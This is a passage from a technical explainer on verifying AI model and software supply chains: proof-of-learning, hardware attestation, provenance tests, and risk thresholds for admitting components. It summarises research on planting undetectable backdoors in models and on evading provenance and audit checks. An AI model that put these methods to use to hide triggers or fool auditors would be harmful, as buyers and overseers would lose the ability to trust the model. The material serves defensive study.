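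Jia and colleagues designed the method to expose someone who had stolen a finished model and claimed to have trained it. The thief would have to invent a training history leading from random numbers to the stolen weights, and they expected that history to contain at least one implausible jump. Their verifier therefore reruns the training intervals with the largest changes. They argued that forging a history should take at least as much work as training the model honestly.

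Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that forging a proof of learning could take less computation than training the model. A forger could invent a smooth series of checkpoints and then adjust the training examples until each checkpoint appeared to lead to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, presented further forgeries. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure verifier without a much better understanding of how training behaves. Both sets of forgeries exploit the verifier's tolerance, since a forged step only has to land close to the recorded weights.

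The firm's problem also differs from the one Jia and colleagues set out to solve. Nobody doubts that the supplier trained the adapter, but the supplier may have used data that it left out of the log. If it did so in one of 200 intervals and the auditor repeats 20 chosen at random, the auditor has a 10 per cent chance of including that interval. Choosing the intervals with the largest weight changes won't help if the hidden training changed the weights only slightly.

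*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to check a training log against a model's checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. If the log places certain examples shortly before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict them better than examples that came later. A verifier can measure this without repeating the training. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught all the forgeries then known from work on proof-of-learning. But a few extra documents in a large dataset would hardly affect the measurements, so the method is better at detecting a false account of the whole dataset than a small poisoned addition.

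Another response is to remove the tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with more digits than needed and round after each operation, which usually removes small differences between machines. When a number falls so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An auditor can then compare digests step by step and find the first one that differs.

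*Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, avoids recording these choices by fixing the order of additions in the software. If two parties who ran the same training disagree, a referee finds the first operation on which they differ and repeats only that one. The result is reliable if at least one party is honest.

Cryptography can also make it unnecessary to rerun the training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a method in which the trainer produces a short mathematical proof that it carried out each step correctly, without revealing the training data. Anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days, and the letter-sorting model is much larger, with billions of parameters.

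An exact rerun of the training is realistic for a small adapter, if the supplier plans for it and lets an auditor see the dialogues in confidence. It would show that the listed dialogues and settings produced the delivered file, but not who wrote the dialogues or whether anyone had poisoned them before training began.

### Records signed by the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran. When a training program starts inside the TEE, the processor computes a digest of it. The program can add digests of the data it reads and the weights it writes, and the processor signs the whole statement with a key that its manufacturer has certified. The firm can verify the statement without repeating the training, by checking the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and comparing the program's digest with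 that of a version it has examined.

Erfan and colleagues mention several systems that use such hardware. Atlas combines TEEs with public logs to record a model's history, while Laminator produces hardware-backed cards describing a model's properties. AICert links a model to its training settings and the digests of its datasets. Such a record could expose the intruder described earlier, who changed the dialogues as the training program read them from disk, because the program would compute digests of what it actually received.

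In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that processors use to sign their statements. Anyone with such a key can sign a convincing statement about a program that never ran in a protected environment. TEE.fail showed that this also undermined the corresponding statements from NVIDIA's AI processors.

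Intel and AMD replied that their designs don't claim to withstand physical attacks of this sort. That is a fair description of the products, but a supplier that trains the adapter on its own servers has physical access to them. The processor's signature then gives little protection against a determined and dishonest supplier, though it still helps against an intruder who can reach the server only over the internet.

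The firm could require the supplier to train at a large cloud company, where the supplier's staff can't touch the hardware. The firm would then have to trust the cloud company's locks and employees, as well as the chip maker. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, hardware-backed training records don't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs, though training an adapter takes far less equipment.

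### Testing descent from the weights

Since the firm has the model's weights, it can check the supplier's claim about the base model without any training records. In the simplest case, the supplier delivers the base model as a separate file, and the firm only needs to compare the file's digest with the one from the laboratory that made the model.

Suppose instead that the supplier merged the adapter into the base and delivered a single model. An adapter trained with LoRA changes each large table of weights by adding the product of two much thinner tables. The firm can subtract the claimed base model's weights from the delivered model's and calculate the rank of each resulting table, which measures how much independent information the table contains. Apart from slight rounding errors, the rank should be low if the claimed base is correct and high if it is unrelated. This test works only if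 the supplier made no other large changes to the weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for models that have changed more. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small groups of weights that work together, and their numbering is arbitrary. Before training, unit 17 could just as well have been unit 4,000. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models started from separate random weights, the matches come out in random order. If one descends from the other, each unit tends to match the unit with the same number.

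Because the researchers know how random orderings behave, they can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of seeing such an orderly match between independent models. They tested 210 pairs drawn from 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own total. The researchers also confirmed that a leaked model from the company Mistral was derived from Llama 2.

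A supplier can defeat the exact test by renumbering the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first lines up the units by how they respond to text. It still separated related from unrelated models after the researchers had retrained whole layers, and it works on models of different designs. It also showed which layers of Llama 3.1 Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2. But it doesn't give an exact p-value, so its error rate is estimated from the 141 unrelated pairs they tried.

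In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program for verifying the lineage of AI models. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the kit first compares two models' designs and then, if necessary, their weights. It measures five properties, including how the numbers that represent different words relate to one another, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 or higher counting as a match. The kit can also search a database of about 150 base models for a likely parent.

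Cisco's test set had 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones. The kit made four errors. Its published precision of 98.1 per cent and recall of 94.6 per cent imply that three were missed related pairs and one was a false match. One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8 per cent, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent. Cisco blames all four errors on extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. It reports no misses among ordinary fine-tuned or quantized models. The cases it lists don't include a deliberately disguised model.

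Cisco says it can confidently class two models as related at the first stage if their specifications are identical, but it also warns that unrelated model families share the same designs. A buyer who wants evidence about a model's origin should therefore check that the kit compared the weights.

The buyer also has to decide what counts as descent. Cisco counts a distilled model as a descendant of the model it imitates, but doesn't treat two models as related if they merely share a design or a dataset (Underhill, 2026, *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security*). Zhu and colleagues treat a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights. A supplier that distilled a competitor's model this way could therefore truthfully say that its model had passed their test, though a licence that forbids distillation might still apply.

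### Testing descent from answers

If the supplier offered the letter-sorting model only as an online service, the firm would see only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, observe that a fine-tuned model often continues a sentence in the same way as its parent, so they send the same random openings to both models and count how often the next token is identical. They make the same comparison with unrelated models, called controls, because any two language models agree some of the time.

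Suppose the supplier's model agrees with its claimed base on 1,500 of 3,000 openings (50 per cent) and with the most similar control on 1,350 (45 per cent). If the two true agreement rates were equal, a gap this large would appear about once in 20,000 trials. The test is positive for descent only if the model's agreement with its claimed base exceeds its agreement with every control by a statistically significant margin.

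With 3,000 openings, precision (the share of reported parents that were correct) was 90 to 95 per cent, and recall (the share of true parents the test found) was 80 to 90 per cent. These results came from two collections totalling more than 600 small models, with at most 4 billion parameters each. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, so a match is more reliable when a firm is checking the supplier's stated base model than when it is looking for an unknown parent.

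In the more varied collection, raising the number of openings from 500 to 2,000 lifted recall from 56 to 77 per cent but reduced precision from 95 to 92 per cent, because the larger sample also picked up similarities between models that had merely learned from similar data. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls chosen at random, precision in that collection fell below 10 per cent. Two medical models may agree just because both are about medicine, so the controls for a medical model should include other medical models.

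Heavy fine-tuning can cause the test to miss a derived model, because the child gradually stops answering like its parent. Nikolić and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, since retraining a model enough to hide its parent would cost nearly as much as training one from scratch. They did not test cases where suppliers deliberately alter a model's answers to avoid detection.

An ordinary difference in prompt format can weaken the test almost as much. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues on 770 pairs of models, using chat formatting for the models that normally have it and plain text for the rest. They adjusted each method they tested so that it wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. At that setting, the Nikolić method found only 19.4 per cent of related pairs. It ranked pairs far better when every model received plain text.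 Zhang, Safronov and Martin were promoting a rival method, but their result is plausible because a base model and its chat version may begin the same answer differently.

Stemma, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses 40 multiple-choice questions to test whether a model shares its supposed parent's mistakes. On each question, the parent confidently gives the same wrong answer however the options are arranged, while an unrelated model usually doesn't. Scholars similarly use shared copying errors to trace the ancestry of medieval manuscripts, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Stemma found 87.8 per cent of related pairs at the 1 per cent setting. However, a supplier that knew where the questions came from could train its model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues also advise against basing an accusation on the score alone.

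That advice is sound even when the supplier isn't evasive. Suppose somebody tests 10,000 pairs of models and only 100 are related. At Stemma's published rates, the test would find 88 of them and wrongly match 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of its matches would be false. As *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, some other methods name the most similar model in a list. They will name one even if the true parent isn't on the list. *TokenPrint* (2026) proposes using its similarity measure more modestly, to suggest possible relatives for closer study.

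The laboratory that trained the base model can run a stronger test if it kept the order of its training text. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same tendency as Choi and colleagues, that models remember recent text better than older text. The test measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage, then checks whether later passages score higher. Since laboratories usually shuffle their text at random, an unrelated model's scores should not follow that order, however similar its training data.

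Kuditipudi and colleagues' test for whether one model descends from another has an exact false-positive rate, which comparing the models' answers does not provide. They found that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its true descendant. They tried their test on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open research models, and in all but six cases the p-value was at most about one in 100 million.

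A version of the test works on text alone, so the laboratory behind a commercial model could in principle check whether the dialogues came from that model. One variant needs only a few hundred tokens but requires the laboratory to repeat the last part of the model's training several times. The other needs several hundred thousand tokens, and 20,000 dialogues would probably contain more than that. But the laboratory would have to agree to run the test, and the researchers tested only models whose training data is public.

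### Checking which model a service runs

A company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly running a smaller or more compressed one instead. The contractor's reseller might have done this, and neither party would have noticed from a few conversations.

An auditor can give the service a standard test and compare its score with the published one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found this check weak against quantized substitutes, which score nearly as well as the original model. A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose the original answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, the substitute answers 78 per cent correctly, and the provider diverts one request in five. The average score then falls by 0.4 points, while chance typically moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points. An auditor would need about 40,000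 questions to see the difference clearly, and rate limits or cost may prevent that.

Comparing the answers themselves is more sensitive. An auditor can run a genuine copy of an open-weight model and put the same questions to it and to the supplier's service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for four Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) and found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave a different spread of answers from Meta's published weights. Some providers may have had harmless reasons, such as compressing the model to make it faster, but their customers were still not getting exactly the model they had chosen.

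*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs fewer repeated questions. The auditor scores the service's answer and ranks it among a set of answers from the genuine model. If the models are the same, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so too many answers near one end reveal a substitute. The researchers tried the test on three major commercial services and on planted substitutes.

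The results for unofficial resellers look worse. Guan cites an audit that found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Of the endpoints it checked, 45.83 per cent failed an identity test, and performance differed from the official service by up to 47.21 per cent. Some services passed the identity test but still behaved differently from the official model. In either case, researchers who used these services may have attributed their published results to the wrong model.

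These audits show how a service behaves only while somebody is testing it. A provider could pass and change models the next day, or recognise the auditor's questions and send them to the genuine model. An auditor can reduce both risks by mixing test questions with normal traffic throughout the contract. Outsiders can't run their own genuine copy of most closed models, so they have to use the official service as the standard. Comparisons with that service can't show whether the official provider has changed the model itself.

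### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A buyer who rebuilds software from source must still trust both the people who wrote the code and the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that the compiler must be trusted too in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson described a compiler altered in two ways. It inserted a backdoor when it compiled the program that checks passwords, and it inserted both alterations again when it compiled a new version of itself. An attacker could then delete both alterations from the compiler's source code, so that anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong. Compiling that source with the existing compiler would still produce another corrupted compiler. Independent rebuilders who used the existing compiler would all get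 the same corrupted result.

David A. Wheeler developed an answer, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose the firm doubts a compiler, A, but has its source code. It compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result should do the same job as A, though its bytes will differ because T translates code differently. The firm then uses this new compiler to compile A's source again. If A corresponds to its source and its build is reproducible, the final result should match A exactly. Thompson's alterations would show up as a difference, since they were never in the source.

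T can have faults, as long as it lacks an alteration that affects A in the same way, so an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in advance. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that source. Another approach is to shrink the part that nobody can check. In 2023 developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, built their software from a starting program of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to inspect by hand.

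Wheeler's method needs a process that gives identical results by two routes, so it doesn't work for ordinary model training. The exact-replication methods described above might allow something similar one day, with two organisations training the same adapter on different makers' chips. So far, researchers have shown this only for models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

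A buyer may be unable to find a backdoor even by examining the finished model closely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find this way if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true.

Their most general result concerns testers who can only ask the model questions. A dishonest supplier adds a hidden check that makes the model change its answer when part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. In the running case, a fraudster who held the signing key could hide the signature in what looked like a long reference number at the foot of a letter. Without the key, no tester could find such a letter in any reasonable time, whatever questions they asked, because they would have to forge a signature. However, someone who inspected the weights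 might notice the signature check.

Another backdoor can stay hidden from someone who inspects all the weights and training data, but the proof covers only certain simple models. In these models, the first layer is made of random numbers and only the rest is trained. The supplier draws the random numbers from a secretly distorted source, then trains the rest of the model honestly. Telling the distorted numbers from ordinary ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. An audit that confirmed the supplier used the right program and data would miss this backdoor unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

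The proof shows that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors, but not that all backdoors are undetectable. Most known attacks on models use cruder methods, and existing tools detect some of them. The stronger construction also does not apply to large language models trained in the usual way.

Later work has brought the threat closer to language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor into the type of network that language models use. A tester without the key can't trigger it, even with access to all the weights. The backdoor may still be detectable, because an inspector might notice that part of the network looks strange. In the same year, Kalavasis and colleagues proposed undetectable backdoors for a wider range of networks, but their method requires the supplier to scramble the model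 with a cryptographic technique that is far too slow for practical use.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes a procedure that a buyer can use to remove the influence of any backdoor in a model without having to detect it. The procedure uses the suspect model's answers to many randomised questions to work out the answer to the real one, so a trigger in the original question never reaches the model intact. The proof that this works covers only tasks in which the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear formula, and no such pattern is known for tasks like deciding how to answer a customer's letter.

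## Deciding how far to trust a component

Nobody can yet prove that the letter-sorting model has no backdoor, and every check described so far lets some bad components through. The firm therefore has to decide how far to trust the model while some risk remains. It can estimate the risk left after its checks and compare that with the risk it is willing to accept.

### What a passed check does to the risk

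Suppose the firm's tools check every new release of a package for a valid signature and build record. One release in 1,000 is malicious (all numbers here are illustrative). The check passes 98 per cent of clean releases and 5 per cent of malicious ones. The remaining clean releases fail for innocent reasons, such as a maintainer publishing an urgent fix by hand.

Out of a million releases, 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are clean. The tools pass 50 malicious releases and 979,020 clean ones, so about 1 in 19,600 of the releases that pass is malicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the answer for any inputs:

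risk after a pass = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)

Here p is the risk before the check, m is the share of malicious releases that pass, and c is the share of clean releases that pass.

A 5 per cent pass rate is plausible for impostors, who can't sign as the real project. Attackers who control the project's real account, as in several of the 2026 attacks, would pass far more often.

| Who publishes the malicious releases | Share of them that pass | Risk after a pass |
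|---|---|---|
| Impostors only | 5% | About 1 in 19,600 |
| Impostors and account hijackers, in equal numbers | 47.5% | About 1 in 2,060 |
| Account hijackers only | 90% | About 1 in 1,090 |

If every attacker is a hijacker, the firm learns almost nothing when the component passes the check, because the risk is about 1 in 1,000 both before and after.

A failed check doesn't prove that a release is malicious either. If all the attackers are impostors, the tools reject 950 malicious releases and 19,980 clean ones, so only about one rejected release in 22 is malicious. Engineers who see about 21 false alarms for every real one may start to override every rejection.

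*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured one such check, an optional rule in the JavaScript package manager pnpm that refuses any release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 failed to install under this rule. Fourteen of these failures came from a single security fix that maintainers had published by hand for an older version of a package. Among recently updated packages, 7.6 per cent failed.

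The rule can recognise an attack only if the package previously had stronger evidence. That was true of 17.5 per cent of the attacked packages that Santos-Grueiro found in npm's malware advisories. Even if the rule caught all of those attacks, the other 82.5 per cent would pass. If the starting risk were 1 in 1,000, a pass would then lower it only to about 1 in 1,190.

### How much risk to accept

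Let B be the net benefit of accepting a clean component and L the net loss from accepting a malicious one, both compared with rejecting it. If a component has probability r of being malicious, accepting it gains (1 − r)B − rL on average, so it is worth accepting only when r is below B/(B + L).

A routine package update might be worth $200 to the firm, while a malicious one might cost $1 million. L is then 5,000 times B, and the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. The firm should accept a release that passes if all the attackers are impostors, but reject the same release, with the same valid signature, if half of them are hijackers. A firm that couldn't survive a $1 million loss should set a stricter limit, because the formula uses only averages.

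With these inputs, the decision changes when hijackers account for more than about 17 per cent of malicious releases. The firm can't observe that share directly, and it will rise if the check works, because impostors who keep failing have a reason to steal accounts instead.

Attackers can also adapt in smaller ways. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and pnpm's rule flagged 17 of the malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those past the rule by using the access they already had to add the missing evidence. They probably had no reason to, since many of the attacks predated the rule and few customers had switched it on. A miss rate from past attacks is therefore likely to be too low once a check becomes common.

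### Long chains and shared records

The firm depends on many links at once. If each of ten links is 99 per cent likely to be sound and they fail independently, the whole chain is about 90 per cent likely to be sound (0.99¹⁰). With a hundred links, the figure is 37 per cent. For the firm to be 99 per cent sure that all hundred are sound, each one would need to be 99.99 per cent likely to be sound.

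Small risks add up. If an application uses 500 packages, each with a 1 in 19,600 risk of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 2.5 per cent, or 1 in 40. A firm might accept each package individually and still end up with more risk than it wants. If the application needs all 500 to run, the firm should weigh the combined risk against the benefit of the whole application. At 1 in 40, the risk is worth taking only if the possible loss is less than about 39 times the benefit.

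Failures often cluster, because one maintainer may publish dozens of packages and a worm can infect hundreds in a day. Clustering makes it less likely that any component has failed at a given moment, but more likely that many fail together. If all the links in a chain of a hundred depended on one account that was 99 per cent secure, the chain would be 99 per cent likely to be sound, but theft of that account would break every link.

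Independence matters even more when the firm combines checks. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of malicious components. If they miss for unrelated reasons, only 1 per cent get past both. If both rely on the same upstream record, a false record can defeat both, and the pair may still miss 10 per cent. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause, about 5 per cent get past both, five times as many as with independent checks.

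A supplier's model card and an AIBOM generated from it count as one piece of evidence, because both depend on what the supplier wrote. Comparing the model's weights with the base model's adds separate evidence, and so does independently rebuilding a package. According to SLSA, a customer who installs the rebuilt copy also avoids faults in the original build environment, even undetected ones.

### An admission gate

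The firm needs a fixed procedure so that the amount of evidence it requires doesn't depend on how busy staff are that day. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that checks outside components before they reach the systems where an organisation trains or runs its models. The gate first rejects file formats that can run code when loaded. It then verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans the packages and model files for malicious code. For high-risk components, it can also use reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine on which the component runs under observation.

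The gate allows, quarantines or blocks each component and records the reasons in a form other software can read. It treats components with missing provenance more cautiously and quarantines a component when the evidence is insufficient. For the firm's purchase, the results might look like this.

| Component | What the gate finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The digests match, but there is no signature | Quarantine until an engineer confirms the digests through a second source |
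| Adapter | The expected supplier signed it, but nobody has checked who wrote the dialogues | Quarantine until the contractor produces a sample of drafts |
| Spare copy of the adapter in an older format | Loading the file could run hidden code | Block, and ask for a format that holds only numbers |
| Inference library | The build record is correct, but the release is a day old | Quarantine for two more days |
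| Container image | The digest and SBOM match, and the scan finds nothing | Allow |

Quarantine is useful only if someone has the time and authority to decide what happens to the quarantined component. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how long the gate takes, how often it holds up harmless components, and whether staff can work out from its records what to do next. They haven't reported results yet. Since few model publishers sign their work, a gate that required signatures would probably quarantine most public models, and staff might soon approve them without checking them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning can't reliably find a subtle backdoor in the weights.

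The approval has to apply to exact files, including those that a component fetches later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep, in which a harmless script listed a dependency without specifying its version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that dependency after the review, too late for a reviewer to find it, and the script would download it the next time it ran.

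Fixing the versions of only the packages the firm chose itself may not help. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of npm updates. For projects with 498 or more direct and indirect dependencies, fixing only the direct ones gave no protection against malicious updates and could increase exposure, because of the way npm selects versions of the rest. The firm should instead use a lock file, which can list the exact version and digest of every package in the application, and prevent its servers from downloading anything not listed.

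### Verdicts from a trusted verifier

For its hundreds of indirect dependencies, the firm may have to rely on the summary attestations mentioned earlier. These use SLSA's *verification summary* format, which identifies the component by digest and records who checked it, when, against which policy, and whether it passed. A summary can also list how many of the component's dependencies are at each SLSA level, for example five at Build Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1.

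An empty list of dependency levels in a summary means that the component has no dependencies, while a missing list means that the verifier makes no claim about them. A "passed" verdict means little until the firm has read the policy, which might require only that a build record exists. The firm also has to specify which signers may sign for which verifiers. In SLSA's example, Google may sign for Google's deployment service, but GitHub may not.

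Two favourable summaries may rest on the same evidence. The format lets a verifier list the attestations it examined, so the firm can check for overlap, but this list is optional. If both verifiers leave it out, the firm should count their verdicts as one.

The firm can also use summaries internally. Its gate could sign one for each component it admits, and its servers could load only components that have one. If an engineer copied an unapproved model onto a shared disk, the servers wouldn't run it. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes a tool, Macaron, that issues summaries so that organisations can reuse a result instead of repeating a resource-intensive check. But a stored result can go out of date, so the gate should be able to withdraw it when someone reports a fault.

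### Stakes, permissions and rollback

The evidence the firm demands should depend on what it will let the model do. These figures are again illustrative.

| Use of the model | Benefit (B) | Possible loss (L) | Accept if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters into folders | $20,000 | $200,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Drafting replies that an employee checks and sends | $50,000 | $1 million | 1 in 21 |
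| Sending replies and approving refunds on its own | $100,000 | $50 million | 1 in 501 |

The firm might accept the contractor's word about the dialogues if the model will only sort letters, but require evidence from outside the supply chain before letting it approve refunds.

Reducing the possible loss can help more than adding another check. Tan and colleagues recommend giving each component only the permissions it needs, limiting its access to files and the network, and keeping its logs in a central place. The routine package update had a possible loss of 5,000 times the benefit. If the package runs on a server that holds no passwords and can't contact the outside world, the loss might fall to 500 times. The threshold then rises to about 1 in 500, and the firm could accept the release even if every attacker were a hijacker.

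Network restrictions do much less against a backdoored adapter, because the firm would send out the adapter's bad advice in an ordinary letter. The firm would do better to have an employee approve every payment and to set an alarm for a sudden rise in how often the model recommends payment.

It should also record which version of each component handled each letter, so that it can find the affected replies if a component turns out to be faulty. Public warnings may come late. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the main public databases still had no advisory on the dforge-mcp attack of 9 September 2026 when CloudSEK published its findings on 20 September.

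Removing a package from a registry doesn't delete every copy. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors, which keep copies of PyPI's files. If the firm installs from a mirror or its own store, it has to delete withdrawn releases there itself.

To roll back quickly, the firm needs the last accepted versions, their lock file, and staff who have practised restoring them. Restoring an old version can bring back a vulnerability that a later version fixed, so the gate should recheck the old version first.

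### Waiting before adopting a release

A buyer can avoid many malicious releases by waiting a few days before installing anything new, a practice engineers call a cooldown. During that time, researchers, automated scanners or other users may find the malware, and the registry can remove it.

Malicious versions of popular packages often disappear within hours. PyPI reports that in the March attack on LiteLLM, it quarantined the malicious versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after upload, by which time users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. For telnyx, another package hit in the same campaign, quarantine took 3 hours and 42 minutes. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) states that it dealt with 66 per cent of malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within a day. It measured these times from when it received each report, so they exclude the period before anyone noticed the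 malware.

A malicious release can do harm within a few hours when customers update automatically. Google Cloud reports that in March 2026 npm removed the malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, within three hours, but the attack still affected organisations in at least 13 countries. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), half of the organisations studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

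Three reviews give different estimates of how many past attacks a delay in installing new releases would have stopped. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites the engineer William Woodruff, who found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* surveys 21 well-known incidents and concludes that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11 and shortened the exposure in two.

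The last column below applies each estimate to a release that has passed the signature check when all the attackers are hijackers.

| Review | Length of wait | Attacks blocked | Risk after a pass and the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos-Grueiro | 1 day | 36 of 41 | About 1 in 8,920 |
| Woodruff, in *package managers need to cool down* | 7 days | 8 of 10 | About 1 in 5,440 |
| *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* | 7 days | 11 of 21 | About 1 in 2,290 |

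On either of the two higher estimates, waiting lowers the risk from 1 in 1,090 to below the 1 in 5,000 threshold. Santos-Grueiro's figure fits this case best, because all 41 releases came from attackers with stolen credentials. The survey of 21 incidents includes several that waiting could not have affected, such as the Log4j vulnerability, which was introduced by accident.

All three reviews probably overstate the benefit, since they can count only the attacks that somebody discovered. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024. Datadog warns that attackers may also program their malware to stay inactive until a typical waiting period has passed.

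*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the release first and suffer the consequences. This is partly true. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and it would receive fewer such reports if everyone waited. But scanners and researchers can examine a release without using it in production, so waiting would probably still catch some attacks even if everyone did it. At present, plenty of people still install releases early. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, had adopted its cooldown setting.

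Waiting also delays security fixes, and *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), which expresses doubt that waiting is effective, points out that a firm often can't risk patching late. Old versions do carry a risk. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that upgrading a Java package was 3.45 times as likely to reduce the number of known vulnerabilities as to increase it, although most upgrades didn't change the number.

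On Santos-Grueiro's figures, waiting a day to install an update lowers the risk of installing malware from 1 in 1,090 to 1 in 8,920, a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points. If an attack through the unpatched flaw would do as much harm as the malware, waiting is worse whenever the chance of such an attack that day exceeds 0.08 per cent, or about 1 in 1,240. The chance could easily exceed that if criminals are already exploiting the flaw, but it wouldn't for a routine update.

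Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, therefore skip the wait for security updates by default. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) notes that maintainers often fix a vulnerability without saying so, and the exemption misses some of these fixes. The firm should base its exemptions on published advisories rather than a release's description, since an attacker could call a malicious release an urgent fix.

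No cooldown length is clearly correct. Among the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied, 64.3 per cent of general delays were seven days. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* supports Dependabot's new three-day default for ordinary updates with a review of 21 incidents, but this appears to be the same survey, so the two are not independent evidence. That survey tested a seven-day wait, and at least one of the attacks it counts as blocked, on a component of the PyTorch framework, lasted about five days, longer than Dependabot's default. Three days still seems a reasonable default for the inference library, because most of the known attacks ended on the first day and every further day delays unlabelled fixes.

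The setting also has to be strict. Santos-Grueiro found that, by default, recent versions of pnpm still install a newer release if no acceptable older one exists.

Waiting before using the adapter would give the firm little protection. A backdoor in the weights doesn't cause immediate harm such as password theft, and if the supplier trained the adapter only for this firm, there are no earlier users to notice a problem.

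### Probabilities that nobody has measured

The firm has some counts to start from, which partly answers the objection that it has invented all these probabilities and that a result such as "1 in 19,600" only makes a guess look scientific. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day among 91,949 that researchers collected from PyPI over 37 days, or about 1 in 1,000. *MalGuard* (2025) confirmed 113 among 64,348 uploads, about 1 in 570. *DySec* (2025) gives a total of 7,127 malicious packages by July 2024, which is 1.2 per cent of PyPI, or about 1 in 83.

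The firm needs to know the risk that the next release of an established library contains malware. Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages from strangers, so that risk could be much lower than these figures, perhaps 1 in 10,000 or less.

The firm doesn't need the exact figure if every plausible value leads to the same decision, which it can check by working through the range. The table uses the threshold of 1 in 5,000 and the pass rates from the first example.

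| Risk before the check | If all attackers are impostors | If all attackers are hijackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 83 | 1 in 1,610: reject | 1 in 90: reject |
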